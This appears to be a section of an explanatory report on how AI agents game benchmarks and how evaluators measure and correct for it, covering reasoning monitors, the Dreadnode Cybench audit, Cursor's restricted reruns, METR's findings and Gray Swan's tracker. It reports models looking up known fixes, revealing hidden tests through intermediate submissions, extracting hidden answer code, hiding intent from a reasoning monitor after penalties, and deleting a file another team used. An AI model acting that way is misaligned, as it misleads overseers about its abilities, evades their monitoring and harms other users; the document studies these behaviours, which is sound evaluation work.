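Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it is one of the easiest ways to find gaming, but this works only when the model mentions what it is doing. Rogero cites a benchmark on which 72% of gaming episodes included an explicit rationale, so a monitor that relied on such statements would have missed more than a quarter of them.

If developers penalise what such a monitor finds, a model may learn to hide its intent and go on cheating, as a reasoning model did in the 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues described earlier. Hochberg reports that they concluded developers may need to avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning. Avoiding it has a drawback, because early in training the model that learned from its monitor's verdicts was more capable than one trained without them. Moya and colleagues' impossibility proofs don't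 rule out detecting gaming by reading a model's reasoning. This method relies on the extra assumption that gaming leaves a trace in the reasoning, and the experiment shows how training can make that assumption less reliable.

### Released models without the shortcuts

Researchers can adjust a published score for gaming by reading the transcripts and discounting the gamed passes, or by removing the opportunity to game and rerunning the test. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at Dreadnode, a company that tests AI security, mainly used the first method. They gave 22 models 23 puzzles from Cybench, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. The agents could search the web, and in the first round they had no instructions against looking up solutions.

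The models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% without any sign of cheating. All but one of the models cheated at least once. GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks, but only two without any sign of cheating.

Kouremetis and colleagues had a model judge read each transcript for signs of cheating. They also had a program search for actions that suggested cheating, because the judge had missed signs of it in transcripts of more than 100 messages. The judge reconsidered cases where the two disagreed, and a person decided any that remained unresolved. The researchers did not measure the accuracy of the whole process, and any cheating that both the judge and the program missed would usually have counted as a clean pass.

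Earlier audits of Cybench had found far less cheating, one in 0.3% of all runs and another in 3.4% of successful runs. Part of the difference is that Kouremetis and colleagues counted a search for a puzzle's solution as cheating even if it found nothing useful. Because the agents had a search tool and no rule against using it this way, "cheating" is also a harsh word for some of what they did in the first round.

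Cursor, which sells a coding tool and its own model, Composer 2.5, used both approaches in June 2026. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how a model audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro tasks, without being shown whether they had passed. It judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. Cursor then removed the projects' histories, blocked nearly all internet access and ran the tests again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's from 74.7% to 54.0%.

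On SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark covering several programming languages, the restrictions also changed the models' ranking. The table shows each model at the highest effort setting that Cursor listed for it.

| Model | Ordinary run | Restricted run | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
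| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5 dropped from third place to last among these six. Cursor has a commercial interest in such comparisons, but this result reflects badly on its own model. The falls in score are only a rough measure of gaming. They can overstate it because an agent without the web also loses legitimate help, such as documentation, and understate it because the restrictions don't stop a model from recalling a fix it saw in training.

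### How to count a gamed pass

Counting every gamed pass as a failure can greatly understate what a model can do. On SWE-Bench Pro, 63% of Opus 4.8's successes used a known fix. If Cursor had counted those as failures, the model's score would have been about 32%. When Opus had to work without those fixes, it scored 73.0%, so it could evidently solve most of the problems whose answers it had looked up.

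The Dreadnode results show the same effect. Kouremetis and colleagues repeated the puzzles with an instruction to solve them legitimately and not to search for solutions. Claude Opus 4.8 had solved 8 of the 23 puzzles cleanly in the first round, and it solved 20 in this one. Each model attempted each puzzle once per round, and the researchers estimate that chance could change a model's result by about four puzzles, far less than this gain of 12. The average for all models depends on how an evaluator treats the runs in which models cheated.

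| Treatment of cheating | Average score |
|---|---|
| Count gamed passes as successes | 41.5% |
| Count gamed passes as failures | 26.1% |
| Leave out every run with an attempt to cheat | 38.9% |
| Tell the models not to cheat, run again and count only clean passes | 36.0% |

Leaving out the affected runs gave a score close to that of the new round, which suggests that the models could solve many of the puzzles on which they had cheated. But if models cheat mainly on tasks they can't solve, leaving those tasks out inflates the score. The models attempted to cheat on 33% of tasks in the first round, so that round alone could only place their honest score between 26.1%, if they would have failed all of those tasks, and 59.1%, if they would have solved them all. A new run is more informative, although some of its passes may involve cheating that the audit missed.

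In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. According to Rogero, Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Counting such runs as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do, but counting them as failures assumes it couldn't have done the work honestly. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of Sol's abilities.

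Whether it is worse for a score to be too high or too low depends on the purpose of the test. A customer choosing a coding model may lose more from an inflated score. In a test of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, a score that is too low could lead a developer to release a model with too few safeguards. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that cheating can make an evaluation overstate what a model can do. But an evaluator who responds by failing every suspicious run may understate it. Finding a published answer is sometimes part of the ability being tested, since a real attacker can also search the web.

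### Whether newer models game more

Studies disagree about whether newer and more capable models game their tests more. Cursor's restrictions lowered Opus 4.6's score by almost nothing, Opus 4.7's by more and Opus 4.8's by the most, but Jain found no such pattern among GPT models. On tasks with no honest solution, Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Gabor and colleagues found no clear trend over time overall, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. Kouremetis and colleagues found no link between how many puzzles a model solved and how often it cheated.

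Task difficulty probably explains some of the disagreement. A stronger model can solve more of a fixed benchmark honestly, so it has less to gain from gaming it. Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that the decline they saw may mean only that gaming has moved to harder tasks. Rogero describes a benchmark on which models that behaved well on standard tasks gamed harder versions, and Helff and colleagues also found that shortcuts were concentrated in the hardest puzzles. Zhong and colleagues instead found more cheating on altered versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. But none of their altered tasks had an honest solution, so greater difficulty gave models no extra reason to cheat and may have made cheating harder.

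Instructions also affect how often models cheat. Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65.2% of the Dreadnode puzzles when no rule forbade it, more than any other model. It tried on 8.7% when simply told not to cheat, and on none when warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Other models responded less. Across all 22 models, the warning cut the number of puzzles on which models searched the web for answers from 161 to 25, but the number on which they looked for answers in the test environment rose from 15 to 20. Eight models still had at least one gamed pass.

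The most recent comparison shows large differences between developers. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which lists how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models from those two companies had the seven lowest rates. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. Newer models are not always worse, since Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

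Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly than most of the other researchers. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The tracker counts this as cheating even though it doesn't raise a test score, so its cheating rates don't show how much to subtract from a model's benchmark results.
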